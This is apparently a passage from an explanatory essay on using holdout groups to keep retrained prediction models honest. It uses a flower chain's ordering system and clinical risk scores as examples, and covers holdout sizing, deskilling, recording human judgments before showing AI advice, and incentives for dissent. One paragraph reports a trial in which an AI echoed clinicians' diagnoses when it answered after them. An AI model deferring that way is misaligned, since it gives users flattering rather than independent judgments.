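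Whether five shops are enough depends on what the chain wants to find out. Suppose a shop's weekly profit varies by about 20% for reasons unrelated to who sets the order. The table shows how large a difference between the five shops and the other 95 must be for the chain to have an 80% chance of detecting it, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm.

| Length of the comparison | Smallest difference the chain can reliably detect |
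|---|---|
| 1 week | 26% |
| 4 weeks | 13% |
| 13 weeks | 7% |
| 52 weeks | 3.6% |

The chain would therefore need most of a year to confirm that its managers earn 4% less. With 20 shops it could detect a 1.9% difference in a year, but the holdout would cost 0.8% of profit.

Five shops are much better at showing that the model is missing something. Each has an event about one week in ten, so there is a 98% chance that at least one has an event within eight weeks. An order of 70 that sells out is hard to overlook when the model expects 40. But head office can't learn from these five shops which of the other 95 has a graduation next week. If a school opens next to one shop, there is only a 5% chance that the shop is in the holdout.

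Rotation helps with this. If a different five shops leave the system every quarter, every shop gets a turn within five years. The chain can also compare each shop's results on and off the system, so five unusually good locations don't distort the comparison.

In *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) asked how large a holdout should be when its purpose is to retrain a model. If n people out of N are held out, the total cost is

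n × (cost per person without a score) + (N − n) × (cost per person with a score trained on n people).

A larger holdout makes the next score better but leaves more people without the current one. One study looked at a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy, which doctors use to decide who should take aspirin. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, the researchers estimated that the best holdout was 10,271 women, or 2.6%. A second method gave 13,313, and the expected total was about 8,170 cases with either method. The researchers didn't have the original patients' data, so part of the calculation uses synthetic data.

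By Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues' figures, a holdout of 10,271 would mean roughly 15 to 35 additional cases of pre-eclampsia over the five years. The range is wide because the paper gives two estimates of the risk without a score. They recommend erring toward a larger holdout, because harm can rise much faster when the holdout is too small than when it is too large.

They also proved that, in a large enough population, using a holdout works better than either never updating a model or retraining it on patients it has already affected. This is partly because the best holdout size grows only with the square root of the population, so a population ten times as large needs a holdout about three times as large. The proof assumes that the true risk keeps changing.

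### People who can no longer judge without the system

The most serious objection to a holdout is that it may not contain independent judgments. A manager who has copied an order of 40 from the screen for three years may go on ordering 40 when the screen is off. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, make this argument about people who consult chatbots. Keeping old data, filtering out AI-generated text and paying for fresh human data can keep a dataset clean, they write, but "cannot restore the independence of the behaviour that produces it." These remedies all assume that AI has not yet influenced everyone.

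They acknowledge in their perspective paper that nobody has yet demonstrated widespread delegation in the strong sense, where people adopt a recommendation with little checking. Direct evidence from skilled work is also mixed, as the endoscopy studies from Poland and Norway showed.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues foresaw a version of this problem, in which staff learn how a score behaves and apply what they learned to patients without one. They argue that the next model should learn from any lasting change of this kind, because the world itself has changed. That answer works if the chain wants to know what would happen if it switched the system off tomorrow, but not if it wants to recover what its managers used to know. If held-out managers now catch two events in ten, the chain will correctly conclude that they add little, but it won't learn that they used to catch eight.

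A milder problem in recent experiments is that some people in the comparison group use AI anyway. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), a randomized experiment, estimated that 13% of the control group broke the rules. That would make a true difference of 4% look like about 3.5%. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), a study by the nonprofit evaluator METR, programmers used AI in three of 54 recorded tasks for which they had agreed not to.

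The other problem is that some people refuse to work without AI. METR (2026) tried to repeat its study with 57 programmers, randomly allowing or forbidding AI on each task they submitted. More programmers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR concluded that its results didn't reliably show how much AI now speeds programmers up. It had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse. An employer can assign shops to a holdout without asking for volunteers, but it can't make their staff want to work without AI.

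Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest using separate staff for the held-out cases. The flower chain could keep a few shops permanently off the system and staff them with managers who have never used it. This conflicts with rotation, which sends managers into the holdout straight from months of copying what the screen shows. A compromise is to rotate most of the holdout slowly, ignore data from each shop's first few weeks in it, and keep two or three shops permanently off the system.

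The chain can also test its holdout for leaks by calculating a recommendation for each held-out shop and storing it without showing it to the manager. Suppose a technical change moves the hidden recommendation from 40 to 45 in some of these shops while demand stays the same. If the orders there rise too, the managers are getting the system's advice from somewhere, perhaps from a colleague in the next shop.

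### Asking before showing

The chain can also leave the system on and ask for the manager's number first. The ordering screen records her 70, shows the recommended 40, and then lets her choose. Even if she accepts the 40, the database still has her 70. This restores independence for every shop, and some effort too, since she has to think of a number.

In *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (2025), doctors diagnosed 100 eye cases before and after seeing the answer of AMIE, Google's medical AI. On their own, the doctors were right 83.7% of the time, and AMIE was right 83.0% of the time. After the doctors saw AMIE's answer, their rankings of the likely diagnoses improved, but agreement on the top diagnosis also rose from 66% to 77%. A hospital that stored only the final answers would have lost about a third of the original disagreement.

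Asking people for their own judgment before showing them AI advice also makes it possible to count how often the advice corrects them and how often it misleads them. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports these counts for five junior specialists. Asking first matters most when people are in a hurry. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, AI generally improved diagnoses, but users also drifted toward its answers, more so under time pressure.

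There is little sign that giving one's own judgment before seeing the AI's makes decisions worse. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomized trial with 70 clinicians, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 9.9 percentage points higher than clinicians with conventional resources, and those who gave their own diagnosis first scored 6.8 points higher. The three-point gap could be due to chance, though a trial of this size can't rule out a small real disadvantage.

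A person's answer can also influence the AI's. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*, the AI in that trial had instructions to reason independently. Yet in a sample of 58 cases, its output included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second, and 3% when it answered first. A company should therefore hide the manager's number from the model until the model has produced its own. One of the workflows in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) does this by having the AI analyze the case before the clinician uploads any reasoning.

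Entering the number takes time and gets boring. If nothing depends on it, a manager will soon type whatever is quickest, and after a few months she may type her guess of what the screen will show. Asking in only a random tenth of weeks would reduce the time and the boredom.

A company can also withhold advice only when the model is likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this on clinicians from hospitals in nine US states. Withholding advice reduced the harm from inaccurate predictions, but clinicians missed more cases. This method also cannot replace a holdout, because people decide without advice only when the model is likely to be wrong.

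### Recording the recommendation and the reason

Storing each recommendation beside the decision is probably the cheapest option. It lets a company separate the orders that followed the system from those that didn't, and give the ones that didn't more weight in retraining, though it adds no new information. Hotel data of this kind made it possible to estimate how guests respond to price, and Amazon's published routes are hard to interpret without the recommendations.

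The share of independent decisions matters a great deal when it is small. *LLM Biases* (Han, Hu and Zhang, 2026) models a platform that retrains on a mixture of choices its users made and choices its AI made for them. The paper proves that repeated retraining makes the recommendations more concentrated. Suppose five kinds of bouquet are equally popular and the chain retrains on 200 choices at a time. The table shows the chance, calculated from the paper's equations, that two customers end up with the same kind once the process settles.

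| Share of choices made by the AI | Chance that two customers get the same kind |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20.4% |
| 50% | 20.5% |
| 95% | 23.9% |
| 99% | 36.1% |

Variety falls very little until almost nobody chooses independently. This is a theoretical result that assumes the AI only repeats what it has learned. A company that doesn't log its recommendations can't tell whether its situation matches the second row or the last.

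An override is more useful if the manager gives a reason. If the reason is "Graduation, Friday", head office knows to expect a high order only once, and someone can check afterward whether the event happened. Over a year the chain might find that 80% of the events managers report are real but that "it's always busy in June" is right only 30% of the time. Since ordering 70 is profitable on average if the reason is more than 40% likely to be true, the chain should accept orders based on specific events and question those based on "it's always busy in June".

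But asking managers for reasons can also discourage them from overriding the recommendation, as Amazon's retail managers may have found. A short list of reasons that takes five seconds to use deters them less than a form that goes to a superior. The box should also be open to managers who accept the recommendation, because a manager may know about a graduation and still not want to override the recommendation because of it. The field studies of car parts, supermarkets, packing and fashion did not test such a box, so its value is still a reasonable guess.

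### Paying people who are right against the system

None of this produces new knowledge if managers have stopped looking for it. Proposed ways to keep people learning include blurring accurate advice and paying for successful dissent. Suppose the chain pays a manager 10% of the difference between what her order earned and what the recommended 43 would have earned. If she orders 70 and the event is real, she gets $16.20. If it isn't, she loses $10.80. She can then expect to gain from ordering 70 only if she thinks the event is more than 40% likely, which is also when the chain can expect to gain.

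The chain has to penalize bad overrides as well as pay for good ones, because otherwise the manager would do best to order 70 every week. The rule also works only for orders above the recommendation. If a manager orders 30 and sells all 30, she may have been right to expect a quiet week or may have turned customers away, and the till records the same sales either way.

An event happens in one week out of ten, so catching every one is worth an average of only $16.20 per shop per week to the chain. The chain could afford to reward a manager for chatting with customers, but not for a weekly phone call that she dislikes as much as losing $50.

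There is little field evidence for such payments. *When Predictions Shape Reality* describes a theoretical proposal to use scoring rules that make honest reports the most profitable ones for competing forecasters. Pay may also not be enough, since revenue-based pay didn't break the pricing habits of Zara's managers.

### Measuring the outcome itself

Some missing information can be collected without local judgment. If a camera or a clerk counted the people who left without flowers, head office would know that 70 people had come to the shop, however many flowers the manager had ordered.

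The chain can count customers in only some of its shops. A method called prediction-powered inference, which *When Predictions Shape Reality* lists among the possible remedies, combines a few true outcomes with many predictions. In its simplest form, it adds the average error in the measured cases to the average prediction. The retrained model predicts 40 for every shop. If the chain counts customers in ten random shops a week and one has an event, the average error is (9 × 0 + 1 × 30) / 10 = 3, so the corrected average is 43. An estimate from one week of counts would typically be off by almost three bouquets, and an estimate from ten weeks by about one.

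Measurement refutes step 5 for the chain's average demand. It is less useful for individual shops, because a camera records the graduation crowd on the day, after the order has gone in. The chain could learn from the camera counts that sales near schools jump every June, but not that a customer's daughter is getting married on Saturday.

Measurement also doesn't replace variation. A shop that charges $12 and counts its customers misses the commuters who saw the price and walked past. Similarly, a hospital that follows up every patient it treated doesn't learn what happened to the patients it didn't treat.

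### Who should bear the cost

Within one company, an experiment often benefits people other than the one who runs it. A held-out manager whose bonus depends on profit loses money to give the other 95 shops a better forecast. The chain should make up the lost bonus.

Organizations that share a holdout can hold out far fewer people than if each ran its own. Suppose 100 similar hospitals each care for 4,000 pregnancies over five years. By the square-root rule, a hospital running its own holdout would need about 1,000 women, a quarter of its patients. A shared holdout would need about 10,000 in total, or 100 from each hospital. But each hospital would prefer the others to supply the women, since it would get the improved score either way, which is a learning externality between organizations. A software supplier that serves all the hospitals could solve this by offering a discount to those that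 take part, or by requiring participation in its contracts. Among competing sellers, a shared scheme could raise antitrust problems, as RealPage's use of private data from rival landlords did.

Holding out some patients from a score can put their health at risk, which raises the question of whether anyone may impose that risk. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that refusing to use a holdout can be the unethical choice, because an outdated score harms everybody while a holdout confines the harm to a few. They accept that this argument fails if it is unacceptable for even one person to go without the score, and they think holdouts are easier to justify for conditions such as tooth decay. Their argument compares total harm, and a pregnant woman in the holdout could fairly object that she bears extra risk mainly to benefit women who will be pregnant later.

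One method of detecting whether a model is changing its own data is worse than a holdout because it requires deliberately misclassifying some cases, which *When Predictions Shape Reality* warns may be unethical. For example, a court can't jail safe defendants at random to see what a model would learn from it.

A hospital or court can reduce the harm by randomizing only close calls. If doctors treat patients whose forecast risk of shock is above 30%, the hospital could randomly choose whom to treat among those between 28% and 32%, where treating and not treating look almost equally good. The expected harm to each patient is then small, but the hospital learns almost nothing about patients at 70%. Nobody should withhold treatment from those patients just to collect new data, so the hospital has to rely on estimates from the records, or on trials done before the treatment became standard.
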